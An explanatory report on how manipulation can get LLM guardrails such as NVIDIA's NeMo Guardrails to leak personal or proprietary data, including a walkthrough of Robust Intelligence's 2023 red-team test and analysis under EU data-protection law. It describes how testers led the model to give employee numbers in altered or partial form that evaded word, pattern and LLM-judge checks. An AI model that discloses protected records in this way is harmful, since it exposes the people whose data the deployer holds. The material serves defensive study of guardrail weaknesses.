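# Personal and Proprietary Data Disclosed by Manipulated Language-Model Guardrails: Mechanism, Measurement and Data-Breach Law

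## How a guarded language-model application works

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces a continuation of whatever text it receives. Companies connect these models to their own data so that the models can answer questions from customer records, price lists or internal manuals that were not in the training text. Because nobody can determine a model's replies in advance, companies also add guardrails, which are checks that run before, around or after the model and block or change inputs, retrieved text or outputs. A user, or text planted in a document the model reads, can still cause the model to disclose data that the company meant to withhold, and the disclosure can get past the guardrails. Researchers showed this in 2023 in a test of NeMo Guardrails, software from the chip maker NVIDIA for building such checks. Why a disclosure happens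 and who is responsible for it depend on how the parts of the application fit together and who controls each part.

### The parties

The model provider trains the language model and usually runs it on its own servers; OpenAI is the best-known example. The maker of the guardrail framework supplies the software that developers use to define and run guardrails. NVIDIA is one such maker, and *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of guardrail designs, lists others, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The deployer is the organisation that offers the application to its customers or staff and decides which data the application can reach. The user types the questions. A fifth party is the person whose data the deployer holds, who may never have used the application.

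One company can fill several of these roles. NVIDIA publishes models as well as a framework. A hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines sends nothing to an outside provider. But the framework maker usually writes its checks without seeing the data they will guard. In the README for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA warns that the built-in guardrails "may or may not be suitable" for a given production use, and it leaves developers to make sure the guardrails meet their industry's requirements.

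From here on, this report uses the invented example of a dental clinic that offers its patients an assistant on its website. The clinic gave the assistant a single database login that opens all 2,000 patient records. It has instructed the model to show each patient only their own record, and it has installed an output check that blocks any reply containing text in the format of a nine-digit insurance number. The clinic is the deployer, and a patient who opens the chat window is the user. The clinic also holds data on the other 1,999 patients, who take no part in the conversation and have no way of knowing about it.

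### One request from start to finish

Suppose a patient logs in and asks when her next check-up is due. Her message can pass through the stages shown in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the NeMo Guardrails manual.

The application receives the message before the model does. If the deployer has installed an input check, it can let the message through, refuse it, or alter it, for instance by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. The check is meant partly to catch manipulation and partly to limit the personal data sent to the model provider. The provider is often an outside company, in which case anything sent to the model also leaves the clinic. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, documentation for a tool that passes requests on to many providers, recommends input scanning to keep personal details from the provider and output scanning to keep them from users.

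The model holds no patient records, so the application has to fetch them. If the deployer's material consists of documents, the application usually draws on a knowledge base. Software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks, and selects those that best match the question. NVIDIA's technical post for the launch of NeMo Guardrails explains that the application then adds these chunks to the prompt, the text the model receives. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A database of patient records more often works by lookup: the model outputs a request containing a patient's name or number, the application runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt. Either way, the record ends up as text in the prompt. The deployer can also place a check here, either on the retrieved chunks or on the lookup and its result, so that records the user should not see never reach the model.

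The prompt usually opens with instructions called the system prompt, which the deployer writes and the user does not normally see. In it, the clinic might tell the model to be courteous, to leave diagnoses to the dentist, and to discuss only the record of the patient who has logged in. The application joins these instructions, the retrieved record and the patient's message into one sequence of text and sends it to the model. Markers in the sequence distinguish the deployer's words from the user's, and model providers train their models to give the deployer's words priority. That priority is a tendency acquired in training, and no separate software enforces it.

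Sources use the word "guardrail" differently. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a broad survey of the field, defines guardrails as rules between users and models that developers usually set through system prompts. Here the word covers only checks that can block or change text, which excludes hidden instructions. According to DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2025), in January 2025 the cloud company withdrew its guardrail for detecting sensitive data and advised customers to add a paragraph to their agents' instructions, telling the model not to give out names, medical details, confidential business information and the like. It restored the guardrail four weeks later. Both measures were meant to protect sensitive data, but the guardrail examined text and acted on what it found, while the paragraph only gave the model more text to take into account.

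After the model produces a reply, the output check allows, edits or blocks it. The clinic's check blocks any reply that contains a nine-digit number. It allows "Your next check-up is on 14 March" but blocks a reply that gives the patient her own insurance number, even though she is entitled to it. It also allows a reply that describes another patient's root canal treatment, because that reply contains no nine-digit number.

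All of these checks are optional. According to the README, a NeMo Guardrails configuration with no checks essentially forwards requests to the model. The clinic has one check, which screens the model's output.

### What each kind of check examines

Guardrails rely mainly on matching patterns, running a trained detection model, and prompting a language model for a verdict. Developers often combine these techniques, and NVIDIA's documentation lists all three for detecting jailbreaks, which are manipulations that get a model past its rules.

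Pattern matching compares text with a fixed form. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a configuration much like the clinic's. One rule matches three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, the layout of a US social security number, and another matches words such as "password" and "token". Red Hat applies these rules to the user's message, while the clinic applies its rule to the reply. Such rules are useful because they are quick and deterministic and need no call to a language model, as Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* also notes. Because the clinic's rule examines only characters, a nine-digit order number triggers it just as an insurance number does.

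Names have no fixed pattern, so developers use trained classifiers to find them. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories or mark the words that belong to one. NVIDIA's GLiNER-PII, for example, marks personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, e-mail addresses and card numbers. Unlike a pattern for digits, it can use the surrounding words as evidence. Other classifiers sort whole messages. NVIDIA trained its harmful-content classifier on more than 35,000 human-labelled samples. Classifiers give a score rather than a certainty, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the guardrail acts. A low threshold catches more and raises more false alarms. NVIDIA's *PII Detection* sets the threshold at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a sample configuration for GLiNER-PII. For Presidio, Microsoft's open-source PII detector,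 which uses both patterns and trained recognition of names, NVIDIA gives a default of 0.2. The two numbers are not comparable because the scores come from different tools. Deployers who keep the defaults are in effect accepting someone else's balance between misses and false alarms.

The remaining technique uses a second language model as a judge. The framework sends it the user's message or the draft reply, together with a prompt that describes the policy, and asks whether the text complies. Some deployers use the same model to write replies and to judge them. A judge can apply rules that no pattern or ready-made category covers, such as a ban on discussing other patients. However, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* notes that a language model's reliability in sorting text into categories is not guaranteed, because it depends on the model's understanding of the categories and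 its accuracy. The wording of the prompt also matters, and NVIDIA tells developers in its *Guardrail Catalog* to treat the sample prompts only as a starting point.

Each check also takes time. NVIDIA says on its product page that five guardrails running in parallel add about half a second of delay, a figure from its own benchmark.

All three techniques work on text. None of them ordinarily receives the identity of the person asking, or a list of what that person may see, unless a developer supplies it. The clinic's rule depends on this information because it concerns whose record belongs to whom.

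### NeMo Guardrails in 2023 and now

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails as open-source software on 25 April 2023, the same day SiliconANGLE reported it in *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). Cohen's *Right on Track*, the company's announcement, listed three kinds of guardrails. Topical guardrails kept an application on its subject, so that a customer-service assistant would not discuss the weather. Safety guardrails dealt with accuracy and unwanted language. Security guardrails restricted which outside applications the software could connect to. The list did not include detecting personal data, although the announcement mentioned privacy among the things that guardrails would help companies protect.

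The 2023 software was distinctive for its control of dialogue. A developer wrote rules in Colang, a small language that NVIDIA designed for this purpose. The developer gave each kind of message a label, which NVIDIA calls a canonical form, and a few sample phrasings. For example, "Hi" and "Hello!" might be the samples for a greeting label. The developer then wrote flows, which set out what the application should do after a message with a given label.

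When a message arrives, the software described in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) searches its stored samples for the most similar ones and puts them into a prompt, and a language model then produces a label for the message. If the label matches one of the developer's flows, that flow fixes the next step. If it matches none, the language model generates a next step by analogy with the existing flows. The model then writes a reply that follows that step. A rule written in Colang is therefore enforced as strictly as any other program code, but a language model's output determines whether the rule applies. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* adds that the system's effectiveness depends closely on the similarity search.

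Alongside the flows, Rebedea and colleagues' toolkit had ready-made checks for factual support, invented answers, and harmful content in the input and output. Each check worked by prompting a language model, and developers could add their own in Python. The researchers evaluated the ready-made checks and the toolkit's steering of topics, but did not measure the disclosure of personal data. Rebedea and colleagues, who worked at NVIDIA, advised against using the toolkit alone where that was avoidable, especially for safety, and recommended combining it with the protections that model providers build in during training.

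NeMo Guardrails added built-in detection of sensitive data in version 0.6.0, around December 2023. The release notes, reproduced in *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*, list support for Presidio and explicit support for separate input, output and retrieval checks.

The software now goes well beyond the three boundaries it launched with. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* groups checks by whether they act on the input, retrieved text, the course of the dialogue, tool execution or the output. PII detection is available for the input, retrieved text and the output. The page lists none for tool calls, through which the clinic's records reach the model, though a developer can write a custom check there.

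For PII, the developer can now choose among three detectors, GLiNER-PII, Presidio and a commercial service called Private AI, and between two responses. Blocking stops any text that contains a match. Masking replaces the match with a label and lets the text through, so that "Hi John" becomes "Hi" followed by a placeholder for a first name. The developer also chooses which categories to look for, separately for input and output. The sample blocking configuration in NVIDIA's *PII Detection* lists social security numbers for the user's input but not for the model's output. A deployer who copied it unchanged would block a patient's message containing her own number but would not check replies for such numbers.

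More recent releases have changed what happens when a check itself fails. A check that fails open lets the text through, and one that fails closed blocks it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 report that, in the engine the library uses for fast input and output checks, output checks on streamed replies now fail closed when an action fails. The engine also now reports errors in reading a content-safety model's answer, which it previously counted as passes. The newest version is 0.25.0, dated 19 November 2026, according to *nemoguardrails*, pepy.tech's page of download statistics. More than half of the downloads over the preceding quarter were of versions older than 0.24.0. That count includes automated builds, and probably also weeks before 0.24.0 came out, so it is weak evidence of how many live applications run the older code.

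## The 2023 test of Nvidia's guardrail framework

Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company with a rival product for protecting AI systems, tested NeMo Guardrails within weeks of its release. It published the results as *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), in two posts on 31 May and 9 June. In three experiments on version 0.1.0, then the newest, the testers tried to lead an assistant off its subject, looked for invented answers that the guardrails let through, and tried to extract personal data from a guarded assistant. Only the last experiment concerns disclosure, but the other two help to explain its result.

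### Staying on topic and getting facts right

For the topic experiment, the testers used one of NVIDIA's own examples, an assistant meant to answer questions about the April 2023 US jobs report and politely decline everything else. The restrictions generally worked on simple questions. With some persistence, though, the testers moved the assistant off the report and then onto increasingly distant topics, including the Franco-Prussian War and the plot of the *Back to the Future* films. Robust Intelligence also found that the assistant could behave very differently after a restart, and by the end of one session the guardrails were refusing a legitimate question about the jobs report. The testers could not tell whether the variation came from the guardrails, the model or both.

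NVIDIA acknowledges both possible sources in *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations*, a page of its developer manual. It warns that models' answers vary by design and that the software sometimes mislabels a message, so that a guardrail misses it or acts when it should not.

In the accuracy experiment, the testers made up a phone company with 50 tariff plans and loaded the plans into the knowledge base. They switched on the framework's fact-checking guardrail, which prompts a language model to compare each reply with the retrieved text. The assistant answered the first three questions almost correctly. In reply to the fourth, it offered a plan number 55 with 30 gigabytes of data a month. No such plan existed, and no plan included that much data, but the fact check let the reply through. NVIDIA told the testers that a language model has difficulty verifying many facts in a single query.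 The testers later built one of their privacy checks on the same fact-checking template.

### The employee table

The privacy experiment tested whether a guardrail could keep personal data in the knowledge base out of the replies. Robust Intelligence made up a table of employees, with one column of nine-digit numbers formatted like US social security numbers. The testers gave that column an invented name because the model might have been trained to withhold anything labelled as a social security number, and they wanted to test the guardrails without that help.

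This is a sensible way to isolate the guardrails, but it makes the set-up weaker than a careful deployer's would be. Later in 2023, Rebedea and colleagues advised combining the toolkit with the protections that providers train into their models, which the testers had deliberately avoided. The experiment therefore does not show how often the model would have refused if the column had had its ordinary name.

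NeMo Guardrails 0.1.0 had no check for personally identifiable information, so the testers wrote their own as Python functions that the framework could run. They described these as a best effort by people new to the product, modelled on other guardrails they had seen in it, and said better ones might be possible. All the checks examined the finished reply. The testers describe no check on the retrieved text, so the model already had the employees' numbers in its prompt when a guardrail ran.

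The experiment's rule was also simpler than the dental clinic's. The clinic has to show a patient her own record and hide everyone else's. Nobody in the experiment was entitled to see any number, so a check only had to recognise one when it appeared.

The testers started with a detector that blocked any reply containing the column's name. This was enough for plain requests, but it missed a reply that gave one employee's complete and correct number without naming the column. The framework's own fact check cannot catch leaks of accurate data, and it approved the same reply because the number matched the table.

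Next they added a number pattern that matched nine digits in groups of three, two and four, with or without a separator between the groups. This is very close to the clinic's output check, and it would have stopped the earlier reply. It missed a reply with the digits in a different layout.

Finally, Robust Intelligence kept the word and pattern tests and added a language model as judge. If neither of the simpler tests found anything, the software sent the judge the reply and the passages retrieved from the table, with the yes-or-no question of whether the reply contained information about an employee's number. The judge missed a reply that correctly gave the last four digits of an employee's number. Robust Intelligence cautioned that its prompt for the judge might have been badly worded, but the question was broad enough to cover part of a number, and the judge had the retrieved passages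 for comparison. The fact check built on the same template had already passed a phone plan that did not exist.

In each case the testers brought the model to give the data in an altered or partial form that the check did not recognise.

The reply that got past the number pattern also gave the wrong number for the employee. Three of its digits came from a different employee's number, and the other six contained a mistake. Anyone who relied on the reply would not have known that it included part of a colleague's number. Robust Intelligence thought that further questions could correct such errors but published no example. It noticed that errors became more common as its requests became more complicated, and it expected better models to make fewer of them, which would help attackers.

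The testers published one successful exchange for each detector, without saying how many attempts they made or how many failed. Since the assistant in the topic experiment behaved differently from one session to the next, a single exchange is good evidence that a check can fail but almost no evidence of how often it does. The testers tried a word, a pattern and a judge, but not a trained classifier, which is one of the main techniques for finding personal data.

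Robust Intelligence built the assistant to show why companies should not connect a model to private data in this way. It argued that they should focus instead on trust boundaries, the points in a system past which every request needs authorisation. NVIDIA also advised against this design in its security guidelines. It told developers to treat the model as if it were a web browser under the user's complete control, and to let it access a company database only when the user is personally authorised to see the records in question. The guidelines seem to date from around the first version of the software, since they call "our initial release" a starting point.

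### The newspaper version

The Financial Times brought the test to a much larger public with *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). It reported that manipulation had led NVIDIA's technology to release personally identifiable information from a database, and that the analysts had needed only hours to overcome the restrictions. Readers of the technology forum Slashdot were discussing the story on 9 June, the day the second post came out.

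The newspaper's phrase about a database had a basis in Robust Intelligence's first post, which ended by promising to show the exposure of PII from a database that the guardrails were set up to protect. The newspaper left out the context that the testers gave.

The employees did not exist. The article mentioned that the analysts had used "their own data sets", but a reader could easily take this to mean real company records, and nothing in the article rules that out.

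The testers had also written the failed privacy checks themselves. NVIDIA had not yet supplied any guardrails for personal data, although a reader of the Financial Times would conclude that its guardrails had failed. NVIDIA's part in the failure was to provide the framework that ran the checks, the fact-checking function on which the testers modelled their judge, and the fact check that approved the first leaked number.

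The article did not mention the version number either, or NVIDIA's warnings that the software was not ready for production. Robust Intelligence's first post quoted the disclaimer, which said that the examples were offered as demonstrations of how to build guardrails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and that developers should strengthen them before real use. The testers added that some of the odd behaviour seemed too fundamental for customisation to fix. They were describing the topic experiment, which used NVIDIA's own example, and their point is stronger there than for the privacy experiment.

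The newspaper also named the wrong product. It wrote of the "NeMo Framework", NVIDIA's larger package for training and adapting language models, but the testers examined only the guardrail software, NeMo Guardrails. The confusion probably arose because Cohen had said in the launch announcement that NVIDIA was building NeMo Guardrails into the larger package.

Other accounts moved further from the original. Technology Law's *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*, a law firm's note to clients, cites the testers' own post, but it also describes personal information coming out of a database without mentioning that the data was fictional. It suggests that guardrails may fall short especially where a model is "trained on 'unsanitized' data". In the test, no model had been trained on the employee table. The application retrieved passages from the table and put them in the prompt,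 so a company that checked only its training data would have missed the problem. The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* called the method prompt injection. In the stricter sense, that term refers to text supplied as data, such as a document, that the model follows as an instruction, whereas the testers typed their requests as users.

### NVIDIA's reply and the testers' interest

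According to the Financial Times, NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes after the newspaper asked for comment. The testers reported on 9 June that NVIDIA had welcomed their findings and resolved one issue, and that it planned to deal with the others in later releases. Neither account identifies the resolved issue. It cannot have been a fault in NVIDIA's own detection of personal data, because the software did not yet have that feature.

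Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research and the author of the launch announcement, told the newspaper that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots that follow a developer's guidelines. He said NVIDIA had released it for the community to explore and improve, and that Robust Intelligence had "identified additional steps" that a production application would need. He declined to say how many businesses were using the software but said the company had received no other reports of misbehaviour. The lack of other reports offers little reassurance, because the software had been public for only about six weeks and the number of users was unknown.

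Cohen's reply is more consistent with the disclaimers in the documentation than with his own April announcement, in which he wrote that the software included "all the code, examples and documentation businesses need to add safety" to their applications, and that developers could write new rules with a few lines of code. Robust Intelligence said it published partly because the press had covered the library as a protection for businesses. Someone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have expected more than version 0.1.0 provided.

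Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in finding fault with NVIDIA's software. It sold a competing product called AI Firewall, claimed to have pioneered this kind of protection, and ended both posts by offering readers a demonstration. The Financial Times reported that it also advised its clients to avoid NVIDIA's software. The posts contain no result for AI Firewall on the same employee table, so they offer no evidence that it would have done better.

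The commercial interest is a good reason to distrust any comparison between the two products. It is a weaker reason to doubt the failures themselves, because Robust Intelligence published its detectors' code along with examples of what got past them, and other developers could try the same thing. The testers' main conclusion, that even the best-designed firewalls should not have the job of protecting a database from a model that can read it, also counted against their own product.

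NVIDIA now supplies its own detectors for personal data, so the failures of three home-made checks are weak evidence of how well the current detectors work. NVIDIA publishes no general accuracy figure for them. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* explains that accuracy depends on the detector, the categories, the language, the threshold and the deployer's own data, and it tells developers to test with representative examples before deployment. It also makes the application that holds a record responsible for checking who may see it.

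A copy of the newspaper's story is in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about harm from AI. The archive's editors reserve "issue" for an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected, and one of their examples is a vulnerability that no one has exploited. The 2023 test fits that definition. It exposed a real weakness in a kind of check that deployers, including the dental clinic, still use, but the employees and numbers in it were all made up, so no real person's data came out.

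## What counts as private information and as disclosing it

In the 2023 test, any reply that contained an employee's number counted as a leak. Real records are harder to judge because a single patient record at the dental clinic holds several kinds of protected information, each with its own definition, and whether a reply is a leak can depend on who receives it.

### One record under four definitions

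Suppose the clinic is in an EU country and one of its 2,000 records is about a patient named Maria Keller. The record lists her nine-digit insurance number, a root canal treatment on 3 March, and the €380 that her insurer paid for it under a confidential price agreement with the clinic. The clinic's software also prints on every record the 30 per cent discount that a dental laboratory gives the clinic on crowns.

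An engineer would probably look first for personally identifiable information (PII). Narrowly defined, PII is information that identifies someone, here Keller's name and insurance number, and PII detectors work from lists of such categories. Definitions vary, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2010 guide to protecting PII also includes medical and financial information that can be linked to a person.

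The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. A root canal alone identifies nobody, but in this record it relates to Keller, so it is personal data. The information does not have to be secret or even factual. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that the term can cover subjective information, which would include a dentist's remark that Keller is a nervous patient.

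The GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the one for medical care. Information about Keller's treatment is health data. Her insurance number may be too, because the law's preamble counts a number that identifies a person for health purposes as health data.

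Proprietary information is business information that its owner keeps from others, whether or not it concerns a person. The laboratory's discount is proprietary but contains no information about Keller. The €380 is both a fact about her treatment and a price that the clinic and the insurer agreed to keep confidential.

| Entry in the record | PII (narrow sense) | Personal data | Special category | Proprietary |
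|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Insurance number | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Root canal, 3 March | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| €380 from the insurer | No | Yes | If it reveals the treatment | Yes |
| Laboratory discount | No | No | No | Yes |

A detector built for the narrow sense of PII would find the first two rows but miss the treatment, which Keller may care about most. The definitions also apply to collections. The clinic's full patient list is personal data about 2,000 people, and it is proprietary too, because a competing dentist could use it to win customers.

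### Personal for one holder and not for another

Whether information is personal data depends on whether someone can identify the person it relates to, and one holder may be able to do this when another cannot. The leading decision is the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, intervened at Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensating them, then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could link to its author. Some of the people affected complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU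 institutions handle personal data, agreed with them.

The legal term for this kind of coding is pseudonymisation, which means that a code replaces a person's identity and somebody keeps the key separately. The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data because the key exists. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but they might not be for Deloitte, provided it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by checking the comments against other information. It is enough that the law forbids identification, or that identification would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice.

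The Court did not find that Deloitte met these conditions. It also agreed with the EDPS on a separate point. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their data, so the relevant test was whether the SRB itself could identify them. The case came under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

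Suppose the assistant tells a stranger that patient 0417 had a root canal on 3 March. The clinic holds the key linking codes to names, so for the clinic this is personal data about Keller. The stranger may have no idea who patient 0417 is, but a colleague who remembers that Keller left work early that day with a toothache might be able to guess, and the clinic does not know which of them is typing. The Court of Justice of the EU held that if a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, cannot rule out that the recipients have reasonable means of identifying the person, the data counts as personal for the purposes of that transfer. Replacing names with codes therefore gives the clinic little protection when it knows little about who is using the chat.

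The model provider's position may be different if it is a processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's instructions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, released its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. The draft follows the Court in judging identifiability separately for each holder, but Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) points out an exception for processors, which take on the controller's view of who is identifiable. If the provider is the clinic's processor, a message in which a guardrail has replaced "Maria Keller" with a placeholder is still personal data in the provider's hands, as long as the clinic can tell whose message it was. *Privacy Corner* calls this reasoning difficult to follow, since the same text could be anonymous for an independent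 company with no better means of identifying anyone. In practice, though, the rule stops a deployer from shedding its obligations by hiring a contractor and withholding the key.

The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the holder-by-holder test into it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Council would keep the present definition and add an article on when pseudonymised data is personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which draws on the privacy campaign group noyb, describes the result as a narrower definition that would regularly leave user IDs and even social security numbers outside the GDPR. Both descriptions could be right, because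 a new article can change how a definition works without changing its wording. Parliament had not adopted a position at the time of the Paypers report, so the existing definition still applies.

### When the model itself contains personal data

Keller's record reaches the model through the prompt. A model can also retain information from its training, and regulators disagree about whether such a model is itself personal data.

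The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers a September 2024 request from the Irish data-protection authority about when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB considers that personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, even though nobody could find a name by reading them. Such a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model and that somebody obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

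Authorities have to judge how likely it is that personal data could be extracted directly from a model or obtained through queries, considering the means that the controller or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use and the cost, time and technology involved. They may reach different conclusions about a model open to the public and one that only a company's employees can use. They should also be cautious about tests that a model passes, because resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The EDPB notes that measures controlling a model's output may make it harder to obtain data through queries without affecting direct extraction. A guardrail could therefore help a developer with the part of the test that concerns queries, at most, and it would not help with a model whose parameters anyone can download.

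The data-protection authorities of Denmark and the German state of Hamburg had earlier taken a different view. Nolte and colleagues report that the Danish authority compared models with statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate conclusions. The Hamburg commissioner argued that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations, and that a language model learns only which pieces of text tend to go together.

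Nolte and colleagues answer that the GDPR applies regardless of the format in which data is stored, so parameters are no more exempt than a compressed file. They also point out that a user can get details about a person by giving a model that person's name, which is not possible with a statistical report. This is a good reply to the Danish comparison, but it does not show that any particular model can supply details about any particular person, which is why the EDPB asks for a case-by-case assessment.

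Their experiment is less persuasive on that point. They altered the parameters of GPT-J 6B, a freely available model, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's surname with "Macron" instead of "Trump". A reworded question still produced "Trump". This is evidence that the model stored the association and that it was difficult to remove. But the name of a US president occurs constantly in training text, and models are more likely to memorise what appears there often, so the result is weak evidence about a private person whose name appeared on one web page. Nolte and colleagues also take the EDPB to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. The Opinion is more cautious, stating that such models are very likely to need a thorough evaluation.

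This dispute matters to the clinic mainly if it trains a model further on its patient records. The EDPB says a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. If the clinic only adds records to the prompt, its assistant handles personal data whether or not the model itself is anonymous. Nolte and colleagues set aside cases where the input supplies the personal data, as when a user asks a model to check the spelling of a CV, but the clinic's assistant works this way.

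### Repeated, restated, inferred and invented information

A model discloses information when its output makes that information available to someone. The disclosure is leakage if the information is protected and the recipient has no right to it. The recipient is usually the user, but could also be someone an assistant emails.

In the simplest kind of leak, the assistant repeats a stored record. If it tells a stranger that Maria Keller had root canal treatment on 3 March, anyone can confirm the leak by finding the same words in the database.

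A model can also disclose a record by translating it, summarising it or restating part of it. "A dentist removed the nerve from one of Ms Keller's teeth in early spring" shares almost no words with the entry but reveals nearly as much. The replies that got past Robust Intelligence's detectors were restatements of this kind. They are harder to detect, but they are still leaks. The EDPB observes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

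Inferences are harder to classify. Suppose the clinic withholds all treatment entries from the model but lets it read the appointment calendar, which shows that Keller had two 90-minute visits in the room with the dental microscope. The model correctly concludes that she had a root canal and tells another patient. No single calendar entry stated the treatment, and there was no obvious reason for a check on the retrieved text to block any of them. This is still leakage, because the conclusion is protected and came from data the clinic held. It would be different if the user had heard everything the model needed from Keller herself and typed it in, because the model would then have reasoned about her without drawing on the clinic's records. The EDPB's draft guidance on anonymisation also covers inference. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*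 (2026), its three criteria for anonymous data are that no record stands out as one person's, that nobody can link a record to the same person's entry elsewhere, and that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data.

Finally, a model may invent a value, such as a plausible nine-digit number when asked for Keller's insurance number. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a random one has a one-in-a-billion chance of being Keller's and a one-in-500,000 chance of belonging to any of the clinic's 2,000 patients. An invented number discloses nothing about her real one. But when a fact has few possible values, such as whether someone has a penicillin allergy, a model's guess will often be right. Measuring leakage therefore requires methods for telling a leak from a lucky guess.

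### Whether the information fits the setting

A true sentence about Keller's root canal is harmless when her dentist reads it and damaging when her employer does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy around this difference in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret.

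Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and the terms on which it is shared. Keller tells her dentist about a medical condition in confidence, for her treatment. If the dentist tells a surgeon who is about to operate on her, the new flow has the same purpose and fits the setting. If the clinic's assistant tells a neighbour, the recipient and the terms have both changed, and Keller has reason to object even if the neighbour does nothing with the information.

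Critics can fairly ask where the norms of a setting come from, since some long-standing customs are unjust and new technology may have no customs at all. Patients, for example, have had little time to form expectations about whether a dentist may send their records to a model provider. Nissenbaum allows people to challenge existing norms by asking which flows of information better serve the purposes of the setting, here dental care and the trust it requires. This leaves room for disagreement, but it gives a deployer a way to decide who should receive what before writing any guardrail. The theory fits proprietary information poorly because it concerns people, whereas the laboratory's discount is confidential because the businesses decided to keep it so.

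### Hard cases at the clinic

The clinic's output check looks for nine consecutive digits, so it lets through a reply that gives only the last four. If the patients' last four digits are evenly spread, Keller has about an 82 per cent chance of being the only one of the 2,000 patients with hers. The clinic could therefore usually trace the four digits to one patient without a name, though a stranger could not. A reply that attaches the digits to Keller's name identifies her to the stranger too, and leaves only 100,000 possibilities for the whole number instead of a billion. Since many organisations accept the last four digits as proof of identity over the telephone, the clinic should count this reply as leakage.

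A yes-or-no answer can also disclose private information. If a stranger asks whether Keller is a patient and the assistant says yes, the reply relates to a named person even though it contains no digits, diagnosis or text from her record. The GDPR's definition of health data covers the provision of health care where this reveals something about a person's health. Confirming that someone is a dental patient reveals little, but the same answer from a fertility or addiction clinic could do great damage. A refusal can also reveal the answer if the assistant says "I cannot discuss her record" about patients and "I have no such record" about everyone else.

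A wrong number next to a real name may or may not be a leak. If the model made the number up, the reply has not disclosed Keller's real number, but the clinic has produced false personal data about her, since the EDPB includes inaccurate data among the personal data that people may extract from a model. If the number belongs to another patient, the reply has disclosed that patient's number under the wrong name. One reply in Robust Intelligence's test was a mixture of the two. The clinic's reply may also confirm that Keller is a patient, which is true and protected even if the number is wrong.

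Information that is already public remains personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, applies the GDPR to personal data that companies collect from public websites. The rules on health data make an exception for facts that the person has "manifestly" made public, but the Court of Justice requires that the person meant, by a clear affirmative action, to make them accessible to everyone. Keller probably does this if she posts a review of her root canal under her own name, but not if a friend mentions it online. Even after her own review, the assistant would disclose something new by confirming the treatment from the clinic's files, because readers of the review could not be sure it was true. Proprietary information, such as the laboratory's discount, generally loses most of its protection once the owner publishes it,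 subject to the rules of trade-secret law.

The remaining case is Keller reading her own file. The GDPR gives her a right of access to her personal data, so a reply that shows her own insurance number is a disclosure but not a leak. Her right does not cover everything in the file. The laboratory's discount is not about her, and a note that her mother has diabetes is about her mother too. The dentist's remark that Keller is nervous relates to Keller, and possibly also to the dentist, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in the SRB case that a personal opinion is closely linked to whoever expresses it. All of this assumes that the person reading is Keller. If her brother is using her unlocked phone, anything the assistant shows him from her file is a leak, even if it would be right to show it to her.

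## The conditions under which manipulation exposes data

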